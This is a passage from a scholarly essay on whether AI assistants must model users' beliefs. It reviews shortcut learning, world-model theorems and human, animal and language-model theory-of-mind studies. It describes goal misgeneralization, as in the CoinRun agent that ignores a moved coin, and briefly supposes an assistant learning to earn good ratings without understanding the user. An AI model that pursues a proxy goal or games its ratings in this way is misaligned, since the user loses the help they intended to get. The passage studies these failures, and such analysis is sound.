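Once both sides adopt this standard, they have little left to disagree about in principle. An assistant that met it would make choices that vary with Maria's situation in the same way her beliefs and goals do. It could still do this without modeling her mental states, as Block's machine would, but nobody can build that machine.

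Whether systems of feasible size and training can get close to the standard without a mental-state model is an empirical question. Dennett's thermostat makes it plausible that they can't, but doesn't prove it. How close they need to get depends on the job. In a company where people learn about files only from folders and emails, two well-tested rules might serve Maria well, and demanding a model of her mind would be pedantic. For a general assistant, the list of relevant changes has no obvious end, so its developers will always have to extrapolate from the changes they have tested to the ones they haven't.

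## Formal arguments about shortcuts and changed conditions

Some mathematical work explains why training so often produces shortcuts. Other work proves that a system that copes with enough changes in its surroundings must carry information about how those surroundings work. It is less clear whether that information must include a principal's beliefs.

### Rules that agree on the training data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its simplest demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well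 on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it had learned the shapes' locations rather than their appearance, so it did no better than guessing when location no longer predicted the shape.

At least three rules fitted the training pictures. The network could have gone by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Training could not choose between them, because it only adjusts a network to reduce its average error on *N* examples:

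*L*(*f*) = [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*_N), *y*_N)] / *N*

Here *f* is the network's rule, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer, and ℓ a measure of how wrong an answer is. The rule affects the formula only through its answers on the training examples, so two rules that agree on all of them have the same error, and more examples of the same kind don't distinguish them. Which rule the network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the assumptions built into its design and training method that make some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, could not have used location in this case.

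Maria's assistant has the same problem. If everyone who asked for a contract during training wanted the latest signed version, then "send the latest signed version" and "send the version the speaker has in mind" have the same training error, although the developer meant only the second. A very large dataset may not fix this either, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, and people usually want the signed contract. One system that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify a scan's hospital, partly from a metal token in the image, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

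### The agent that ran past the coin

A system that acts can fail in a more worrying way than one that labels pictures, because it may stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their best-known example is an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still skillfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

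To tell this apart from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of what an agent does in the new conditions. One treats it as pursuing some reward, and the other as carrying out a fixed routine with no particular aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the intended reward is low but the goal-directed explanation fits the behavior better. (This is close in spirit to Dennett's intentional stance, except that the goal one ends up attributing is not the one the designer wanted.)

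Varying the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of them. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the agent kept learning in the altered levels but received no information about reward there. Some tasks needed more variation. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the usual corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

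These results fit the behavior view well, since nobody had to give the agent a model of anything. But the researchers knew which feature to vary. The developer of a general assistant would have to guess which of the many features that correlate with people's wishes in the training data will later stop correlating with them.

### Two assistants and a changing share of false beliefs

Going to the coin works wherever the coin is, so learning that rule doesn't hurt an agent's performance. But inferring a speaker's beliefs may be less accurate than a shortcut on ordinary requests, and training can then favor the shortcut.

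In an invented example, assistant A always takes a request literally, and it is right exactly when the speaker's belief about the situation is true. Assistant B infers what the speaker believes and is right 90% of the time, whether the belief is true or false. If a share *p* of speakers have a false belief, A's accuracy is 1 − *p* and B's is 0.9, so the two are equal at *p* = 10%. At *p* = 5%, A scores 95% and B 90%, so training that rewards correct answers favors A. At *p* = 50%, A falls to 50% while B stays at 90%.

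A developer who knows this can change the outcome without changing either assistant, by collecting more training cases with false beliefs or by weighting mistakes in those cases more heavily. At *p* = 5%, weighting them slightly more than twice as heavily as other mistakes is enough to put B ahead.

However, the example assumes that B's accuracy stays the same, which is just what the model view needs to show. B's score of 90% is an average over speakers with true beliefs and speakers with false ones, and it could hide a large difference between them. Suppose B is right for 92% of speakers with true beliefs but only 52% of those with false ones:

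| Speakers with a false belief | A | B, equally accurate for everyone | B, worse on false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 72% |

When 5% of speakers have false beliefs, nobody could tell the two versions of B apart by their overall scores. A score of 90% under those conditions is compatible with anything from about 47% to 95% when half of the speakers have false beliefs. An assistant that scores 47% is always wrong about false beliefs, so it has all the disadvantages of B and none of the benefits.

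B may be less reliable with misinformed speakers than with informed ones. If only one speaker in twenty has a false belief, B has few examples to learn from, and false beliefs vary more than true ones. Someone who holds the model view has to argue that what B learns about informed speakers carries over to misinformed ones, as it would if B had a general grasp of how people form beliefs. Testing B separately on speakers with false beliefs would show whether it handles familiar kinds of mistake, but not new kinds.

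An assistant could also combine the two methods, taking requests literally unless something suggests that the speaker is misinformed. If it could recognize those cases with little computation, it would do better than both A and B. Simulations in *Factive mindreading* (2026) suggest that we should expect systems with limited resources to be selective in this way. Even the more sophisticated simulated agents represented others' beliefs only when they had to.

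### Low regret under every shift

If shortcuts fail when conditions change, perhaps a system that works under every change can't be relying on them. The idea goes back at least to Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970. The theorem is much weaker than its common reading, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. It even allows a regulator that takes the same action in every situation, which is not a model in the ordinary sense.

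Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove something closer to the popular reading. They consider an agent that makes a single decision and then receives a score, its utility *U*, which depends on the decision and on the state of the world. Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible result, but here it is the difference in expected utility between the best policy π\* and the agent's policy π:

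δ = E[*U* | π\*] − E[*U* | π]

A *causal model* represents the world as a set of variables and specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value. The theorem concerns an agent that knows which intervention has taken place and keeps its regret below δ under every intervention that changes a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions.

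The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the world on which its score depends, and that the best policy depends on how the world is, since otherwise the agent could ignore the world. Under all these assumptions, the agent's choices are enough to work out an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. The errors in the model grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and vanish if the agent is optimal. This holds for "almost all" environments; the exceptions have finely tuned probabilities. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can find low-regret policies.

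The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent's choice flips. Suppose an assistant has to send Maria's client either the file now in Drafts or the signed version, and scores 1 for sending the one Maria wants and 0 for the other. She wants the Drafts file if she knows about the swap and the signed version if she doesn't. We want to find *r*, the probability that an email from her colleague will make her aware of the swap (she might not read it), but we can observe only which file the assistant picks.

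If the email arrives, the Drafts file scores *r* on average and the signed version 1 − *r*, so the Drafts file is ahead by 2*r* − 1. If somebody makes sure that Maria doesn't find out, the signed version is ahead by 1. Now tell the assistant that the email arrives with probability *q* and that otherwise Maria stays unaware. The Drafts file's lead is then:

*q*(2*r* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = 2*qr* − 1

This is zero when *q* = 1/(2*r*). If we raise *q* gradually and an optimal assistant switches to the Drafts file at *q* = 0.625, then *r* must be 0.8. If *r* is below a half, the same method works with an intervention that makes her aware. Repeating the procedure without the email shows whether the email affects what she knows. An assistant with some regret may switch a little too early or too late, so the recovered *r* is approximate.

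The recovered model includes what Maria knows because her knowledge is one of the variables and determines which file is right. If she wanted the signed version no matter what she knew, the theorem would not require the assistant to have learned anything about her knowledge. The argument also depends on the interventions including changes to her knowledge. An assistant that coped with every change to the folders and emails, but no other changes, might need only the two patched rules from earlier.

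Real assistants are unlikely to meet all the theorem's conditions. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to have learned a less complete causal model. That seems reasonable, but we can't infer from the theorem whether a particular assistant's partial model will include beliefs. The theorem also assumes that decisions don't affect the world, but asking Maria a question may change what she believes. This may not matter much, because *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the theorem to sequences of decisions in which actions do affect the world.

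### Reaching many goals in one world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. The world has a finite number of states, and the probabilities that govern it never change. The agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is now a failure rate.

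Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues construct an estimate of *P* whose error is at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.075 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of up to 1,001 steps. So an agent that can pursue long enough goals must have learned a lot about its world, even if it fails quite often.

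This proof also relies on the point at which the best choice changes. Suppose Maria answers any given reminder with probability 0.3, and an assistant is about to send her 100 of them. Its first action commits it to getting either at most *r* answers or more than *r*. Aiming for more than *r* is safer when *r* is small, but an optimal assistant switches to aiming for at most *r* once *r* reaches 30. That switching point reveals her answer probability of 0.3.

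However, Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that only has to get the next step right, even if the agent is optimal. This limits what the theorem implies for an assistant whose training judged each reply on its own.

They also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theory predicts.

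### When the important part of the world is hidden

The agent in Richens and colleagues' work sees the whole state of its world, but Maria's assistant can't see what she believes. Three papers from 2026 extend this line of work to partly hidden worlds.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that a similar bound holds for agents that see only part of the state and sometimes act at random, as long as their failure rate is below a half. The bound holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals used in the proof concern the real state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it. The agent may therefore reach a goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This suggests that what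 counts as success in training matters for assistants. Whether Maria got the file she wanted depends on her actual beliefs and goals, but the assistant can observe whether she gave a good rating, and it might learn to get good ratings without learning much about her.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and assumes only that it does well on average. He reduces prediction to bets between two options with success probabilities *u*₁ and *u*₂. If the agent picks the worse option with probability *w*, its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is:

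*w* × |*u*₁ − *u*₂| / max(*u*₁, *u*₂)

If one bet succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%, an agent with regret of 5% picks the worse one less than 9% of the time. An agent with low average regret therefore can't often be wrong when there is a clear favorite. When the better bet differs between two histories, the agent's memory has to distinguish them. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test.

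Yamin and colleagues' own result comes closest to Maria's case. They consider two hidden conditions that lead to the same visible situation but require different actions. In the two versions of the contract story, Maria uses the same words about the same folders on Wednesday, and only the earlier events differ. If the assistant's memory were also the same in both, it would send the signed contract with the same probability *x* in both. It would then be wrong with probability 1 − *x* in one version and *x* in the other, and one of these is at least a half. For an assistant to do well in both versions, its memory must therefore differ between them.

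They also calculate how different the memories must be. If the assistant always reaches the point where it has to choose a file, loses one point for choosing the wrong one, and averages within 0.05 points of the best possible in both versions, then its memories in the two versions must differ by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). This figure leaves aside discounting, which makes later rewards count for less.

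However, memory can be anything the assistant retains from its history. An assistant that only stored the colleague's email would meet the requirement without representing how Maria interpreted it. To establish more than a difference in memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of actions for a rich set of additional goals. Such a memory also contains enough information to reconstruct approximately how the world responds to the agent's actions. By analogy, the more tasks an assistant has whose success depends on what Maria believes, the more its memory must contain about her beliefs.

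### Information in the choices, structure in the system

These theorems show that an agent that performs well across enough goals or shifts must have information about the world, and that an observer can extract that information from the agent's choices. They don't show that the information is held in a distinct part of the system. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

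If Block's lookup machine stored the best action for every goal and situation, it would meet the conditions of the theorems, and an observer could recover the world's probabilities from its choices. In that sense it would contain a world model, although it only looks up entries in a list. A mental-state model must also be an internal state that the assistant actually uses. The theorems therefore don't refute the argument that a system without an explicit model can express any behavior. But they do show that such a system, if it is good enough, must have learned what a model would contain, so it is less of a shortcut to competence than it might appear.

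All of these theorems treat other people as part of the environment. They don't distinguish beliefs from desires or represent people as agents who choose based on both. Some models and simulations do, but they show when reasoning about minds helps, not that it is necessary. *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-theoretical model in which strategies with and without theory of mind compete in a population. Strategies with theory of mind came to prevail, provided that the agents were imperfectly rational and uncertain about higher future gains. These strategies also evolved a bias toward optimistic beliefs, so the winning strategies did not have the most accurate picture of others.

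Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, give a reason to expect that general social skill depends on inferring mental states. Social situations vary so much that people can't plausibly have learned or evolved a separate strategy for each one. Like the argument that no assistant of feasible size can store an answer for every situation, this rules out a separate rule for every case but doesn't show that the general rule must involve beliefs and desires.

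### Accurate prediction without the law

A system can predict the positions of planets accurately without learning what determines them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of its planets' positions around a star. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

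The researchers then trained the same network a little further, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network relied on Newtonian mechanics, this should have been easy. When they searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they found a different and nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of these formulas didn't include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the right law every time.

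This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the network's original task was to predict positions, with no actions to take and no variety of goals to reach. One can predict an orbit from its shape without knowing about forces, as Kepler did before Newton. The result illustrates Nayebi's point that training need not produce distinctions it never tests. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points to the network's inductive biases as the reason it missed the law. That fits earlier work, cited by Vafa and colleagues, in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravitation.

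Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a network instead tends to treat different boards alike if they allow the same moves. They trained networks on records of games until nearly all of the moves the networks predicted were legal. When they then trained one of them to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same legal moves. Networks that relied less on the actual board also did worse at learning new tasks about it, such as judging which color had more pieces. These were fairly small networks trained on a single kind of data, so the results may not carry over to language models, whose training is far broader.

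An assistant could merge mental states in the same way. Maria may not have heard about the swap, or she may have heard and want the client to have the signed version anyway. The assistant should send the same file in both cases, so training on sending files would give it no reason to distinguish them. But the difference matters if she then asks it to delete "the contract in Drafts". If she knows about the swap, she wants an old draft deleted, and if she doesn't, she is asking the assistant to delete what she takes to be the signed contract.

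## How much mind reading people and animals use to understand others

The theorems concern idealized agents, but human listeners follow other people's intent, often in new situations. If they did this without modeling speakers' minds, the model view would be wrong. Finding that they do model minds would show only that this method works, since a machine might use a different one. Psychologists disagree about how much of everyday understanding depends on taking speakers' knowledge into account, but they have found that people do this less consistently than one might expect.

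### Reaching for the wrong candle

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated a participant and a "director" on opposite sides of an upright 16-slot grid of everyday objects. The director, who was secretly working for the experimenters, followed a script to tell the participant how to rearrange the objects. The participant could see into a few slots that were closed on the director's side. In one arrangement, the participant could see three candles and the director only the two larger ones. When the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the medium-sized one.

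In 23% of trials like this, participants reached for the object the director couldn't see, and in 17% they went on to move it. They never did so when the closed slot held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. They looked at the hidden object more than half a second before they first looked at the right one, and they took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right one than in the control trials. In a second experiment, 40 new participants put the objects into the closed slots themselves, to test whether the first group had just lost track of which slots were closed. They still reached for the hidden objects 20% of the time.

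Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes start with whatever fits the words from their own point of view, then use their knowledge of the speaker to correct that interpretation. Participants made more errors in a later version of the experiment by Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003). They tried to move the hidden object in 30% of cases, and 71% of participants did so at least once in four opportunities.

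Adults like these could easily say where Sally will look for her marble. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* argues more generally that people who easily pass tests of theory of mind vary a great deal in how much they use it in conversation. So people show a gap similar to the one Riemer and colleagues found in language models, between predicting what others will do and acting on that prediction.

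### The speaker's share of the work

The script may have caused many of the errors. In another arrangement, the director had to say "the tape" when he meant a cassette, while the participant could also see a roll of sticky tape in a slot closed off from the director. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, argue that real speakers don't talk like this. Speakers who know that the listener can see extra objects will be more precise, and a listener who expects that precision has good reason to pick the object that best fits the words.

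Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, tested this online with 116 pairs of people. Some directors had to use the wording of the 2003 study, and others could write what they liked. Listeners chose the hidden object 51% of the time with the scripted wording and 20% of the time without it. The unscripted directors were more precise even though they didn't know what was in the closed slots, writing things like "the clear audio cassette tape" when they could see only one tape. Most of the remaining errors came from three of the eight sets of objects. The worst set had two hairbrushes, which hardly any description a director would think of could tell apart.

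Hawkins and colleagues explain these results as a division of labor. In a simplified version of their model, a listener gives weight *w* to the speaker's perspective and 1 − *w* to their own. The speaker's perspective always leads to the right object, and the listener's own does so with probability *s*:

accuracy = *w* + (1 − *w*)*s*

Moving from *w* = 0 to *w* = 1 therefore raises accuracy by 1 − *s*. Working out what the speaker can see gains a listener only five percentage points if speakers are usually precise and *s* is 0.95, but fifty points if the words fit both objects equally well and *s* is 0.5. Since this work takes effort, it makes sense to do little of it until the speaker turns out to be vague. Consistent with this, the listeners' errors fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth.

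Hawkins and Goodman go further and say that the errors come from theory of mind, because listeners anticipate what a speaker in that position would say. This seems to credit listeners with too much mind reading, since they could have learned that people are usually precise without considering what this particular speaker can see. Researchers also disagree about when listeners use the speaker's perspective. *Listeners' eyes show spontaneous sensitivity to perspective* describes much later research in which listeners seem to weigh that perspective together with other cues, rather than using it only as a later correction.

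### The right answer without thinking about the speaker

Correct responses in this task are also hard to interpret, because a participant can do well by ignoring the closed slots, which requires attention but no thought about the director.

Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, found a way to tell the difference. In 21 pairs of students, a director and a follower each saw four cells on a screen. Both believed that only the follower could see what was in the one gray cell. Partway through, Rubio-Fernández secretly shifted the gray cell on the director's screen. The director might then see an orange fish and a blue one, and ask for "the orange fish". On the follower's screen, the blue fish was in the gray cell, so a director who couldn't see it would have had no need to mention color.

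Every follower clicked on the right pictures, but when questioned afterwards, 16 of the 21 said they had suspected that the director could see into the gray cell. Another had noticed the extra detail but thought the director was just being helpful. The other four had noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the cell. These four would count as excellent perspective takers by the usual measures, although they were probably thinking about the director least. They resemble Maria's habitual assistant in this way.

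Most followers kept track of what their partner knew even though the task didn't require it. But the task was very easy, with four pictures and no time pressure, so it can't show how often people do this in a fast conversation.

### A fast system and a slow one

People can reason about almost any belief, but such reasoning is slow compared with the pace of conversation. In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, Apperly and Butterfill (2009) propose that people have a fast, limited system for simple cases and a slow, flexible one for the rest.

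An example from Apperly and Butterfill shows why full belief reasoning is demanding. A woman reaches for the salt because she saw white grains, took them for sugar and wants to sweeten a pie. To explain this, an observer has to combine what she saw, what she concluded and what she wants, and nothing limits in advance which other facts about her might matter. A fast system can't do all that, so Apperly and Butterfill suggest that it tracks something simpler, which guides action as a belief does but can't have the full range of content that beliefs can.

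They model the proposal on research about number. When 14-month-old infants see three objects go into a box, they tend to search it three times, but when they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults who have no time to count can also judge exact numbers only up to three or four. This cut-off, which they call a *signature limit*, is evidence that both groups use the same quick system, separate from counting.

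Belief tracking should have signature limits too. Infants and chimpanzees seemed able to register whether someone sees an object but not how it looks to that person. No study had shown infants tracking a belief that combined an object's features with its location, such as the belief that the red ball is in the cupboard. A system like this might register that Maria last saw the contract in Drafts, but it probably couldn't take into account an email that explains the swap and a client who prefers the old wording.

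In *Submentalizing*, Heyes (2014) doubts that the fast processes track mental states at all. The best evidence that they do came from an experiment using pictures of a figure facing one wall of a room, with dots on the walls. Participants had to confirm how many dots they themselves could see, and they were slower when the figure could see fewer than they could. They seemed to work out the figure's view involuntarily. But when Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow, they found an effect of similar size. An arrow can't see, but it draws attention to one side of the picture as a face does, which could explain both results.

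Heyes uses the term *submentalizing* for general processes, such as shifts of attention, that don't represent mental states but produce behavior that looks as if they did. Heyes thinks these processes could get people through a wide range of everyday social situations. This would fit the behavior view, since people would be relying on shortcuts much of the time.

Santiesteban and colleagues also ran the grid task with a picture of a camera in place of the director, and participants did about equally well with either. Rubio-Fernández objects that the "director" was also only a picture, so participants had no real mental states to track in either condition. In her view, this makes the task a poor way to study conversation. The objection seems right. The experiments show that simple processes can be enough for the task, but not that people use nothing more with a real partner.

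### Toddlers who don't look ahead

Studies of infants once seemed to show that belief tracking begins long before children pass the standard tests at about four. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-olds a slice of watermelon moving from a green box to a yellow one while an actor couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when the actor then reached into the yellow box, as if surprised. Critics pointed out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" would explain this equally well.

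Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) instead recorded where two-year-olds looked just before a mistaken person acted. The children seemed to expect the person to go where the mistaken belief would lead, but this finding has not held up well. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the study with 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. Two of the original experimenters took part, but the team found no evidence that the children anticipated the action. If children don't look ahead, researchers can't use this test to learn what they think the person believes. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports two more failures with young children, and on one measure the 25-month-olds looked significantly more at the wrong door.

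Many laboratories then jointly tested a simpler question, whether people's gaze differs depending on whether an agent knows where something is. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found clear evidence of this in 703 adults. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions. They leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the test failed to detect it. The adult result is good evidence that people track what others know without being asked to, but tracking knowledge and ignorance is simpler than tracking false belief.

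Children's predictions can also resemble the shortcuts that machines learn. In *Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers integrate situational constraints*, participants watched an agent repeatedly take one of two paths to a goal. When something blocked that path, adults looked toward the open one, while two- and five-year-olds still looked toward the blocked one. The children predicted from what the agent had done before, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved.

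### What chimpanzees know about what others see

Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a person struggling with a problem, such as food out of reach. Sarah usually chose the photograph that showed the solution, and Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she understood what the person was trying to do. Researchers have since found that chimpanzees go for food that a dominant rival can't see or didn't see someone hide. Similarly, when scrub jays recover stored food in front of a competitor, they prefer food that bird watched them hide.

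In 2007, Penn and Povinelli argued that none of this requires animals to represent mental states. An animal could learn how others behave after facing food, or after being present when someone hid it, and act on those patterns. In their view, assuming that the animal also has an idea of "seeing" or "knowing" would add nothing to the explanation.

Some results are hard to explain with simple rules of this kind. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a person who sat feeding a chimpanzee, then stood up and turned toward a second bucket of food. Chimpanzees would normally rush to the second bucket first, but they stayed where they were for longer if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from that direction. The person's movement was the same in both cases, so the chimpanzees seem to have taken account of the person's likely goal. However, a rule that includes the walkie-talkie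 could also explain this.

False beliefs are a harder test, and for years apes showed no reliable sign of passing one. Krupenye and colleagues (2016) then tried the looking-ahead method developed for infants, and the apes passed, as Bugnyar (2017) reports in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*. This method has a poor record with toddlers, which is a reason for caution, but apes have also succeeded on a different measure. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, a person tried to open a box after someone had moved an object out of it. A person who knew about the move presumably wanted the box open for some other reason, whereas one who didn't know wanted the object. As a group, the apes helped differently in the two cases.

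This test resembles Maria's request, though it involves no words, because the right way to help depends on what the person didn't see. But an ape could pass by noticing whether the person was there during the move, without representing a belief.

### When patching a rule gets expensive

An experimenter can change what someone knows only by changing something in the world, such as where a person stands or which way they face, and the animal must perceive that change to respond to it. So every explanation of the form "she saw it, so she knows" has a rival of the form "she faced it, so she'll go there". If a new experiment contradicts the behavioral rule, a critic can revise the rule afterwards by adding a clause, as the designer of Maria's assistant could add clauses about emails and lunches. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* names this problem as one of the main difficulties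 of nonverbal tests.

Adding clauses to behavioral rules makes the explanation more complicated. Suppose ten kinds of evidence can show what someone knows, and that person's knowledge affects five kinds of action. Rules that connect each kind of evidence directly to each kind of action need 10 × 5 = 50 links. If the observer has a single internal state in between, ten links lead into it and five lead out, for a total of 15. An eleventh kind of evidence then adds one link instead of five. The primatologist Andrew Whiten made an argument of this kind in the 1990s. It supports an intermediate state, but a critic can still say that the state represents something like "was facing the food" rather than knowledge.

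An explanation based only on learned rules about behavior is much harder to patch when the animal has never seen how others behave with the objects in the test. The *goggles test* creates such a case. An animal learns from its own experience that one novel object is see-through and another is opaque, then watches someone else use one of them. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) ran a version with apes, using barriers that looked identical from a distance. Some apes learned up close that the barrier was see-through, and others that it was opaque. All of them then watched a film in which a person went behind the barrier while an object moved. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked toward the place where the person would mistakenly search.

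Both groups saw the same film, so the film could not have produced the difference. A critic could propose that the animals followed the rule "others don't act on events behind things I couldn't see through". But an animal with that rule applies its own experience of seeing to someone else, which is most of what it takes to attribute seeing. It may still have no concept of belief. Dogs failed this kind of test because they did not use their own experience of a barrier to judge what a person could see through it.

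### Where listeners need more than cheap cues

In ordinary conversation, speakers are precise, both people see much the same things, and a listener who takes the words at face value is usually right. People seem to consider what the speaker knows mainly when these conditions don't hold. Some of Keysar and colleagues' participants pulled their hand back from the hidden object, and Hawkins and colleagues' listeners made fewer errors after a few confusing instructions. The followers who noticed the odd wording about the fish had to consider what the director could see. Simple cues are therefore most likely to be insufficient when people repair misunderstandings or handle unfamiliar situations. The experiments show that people use knowledge of the speaker's mind in these cases, but not that they would fail without it.

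Much of this may not apply to a system trained on text. People limit their perspective taking because it competes for memory and attention, and a system with different limits may cut back on something else or on nothing. People typically err because they can see the hidden candle themselves. The closest equivalent for Maria's assistant would be a file that it can read but she hasn't seen, and we can't infer how often that would mislead it from error rates with a grid of household objects. The goggles test depends on the subject having looked through a barrier, while a system trained only on text has only descriptions of what people can see.

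A model trained on human writing may also learn in a different order from a child. In Apperly and Butterfill's account, a child has the quick system first and develops flexible reasoning over several years, with the help of language. The model starts with many explicit descriptions of beliefs, so it might explain a mistaken belief fluently but not keep track of what people know quickly and reliably.

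Apperly and Butterfill's method should carry over to assistants better than the human results do. Researchers could give an assistant requests from people who missed a file's move, then from people who misread its label, then from people who heard about it from someone who was wrong. A sharp drop in accuracy at one of these steps would be a signature limit and would help show what the assistant had been tracking.

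## Question-answering tests with altered and matched problems

Researchers who test language models, like those who study apes, have to exclude every simple rule that would produce the same behavior as modeling a mind. A model that answers that Sally will look in the basket may be tracking what she has seen, or her story may have appeared many times in its training data. Models are easier to test than apes in one respect, because a researcher can change a single word of a story and give it to the same model again without the model remembering the earlier version.

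Researchers alter the Sally-Anne story in two ways. They can keep the facts about who saw what and change everything else, so that Sally's marble becomes Maria's contract, for example. The right answer then stays the same apart from the names. Or they can make a small change that reverses the right answer, such as letting Sally watch through a window as Anne moves the marble.

A model that had only memorized Sally's story would fail when the characters and objects were new. A model that relied on the rule "people look where they last put things" would pass those stories, but it would fail if Sally stood at the window and saw someone move the object.

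### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did about as well on false-belief tasks as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of the stories the model had passed. In the original version of one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Asked to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

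Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a friend told her to ignore the label because the bag held popcorn and she believed the friend. It was 87% even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. It gave the same answer when the containers were transparent, when the cat sat on them rather than in them, and when Mark had phoned John about the move. It was also 99% sure that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was in the basket. (That version adds that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might confuse a person too.)

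Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred products like 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has scored over 99%, but we should still doubt that it has learned to multiply. The example shows how averages can mislead, but it also shows a weakness in the argument, because many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Before concluding anything from a failure on an altered problem, we need to know whether the alteration made the problem harder in some other way.

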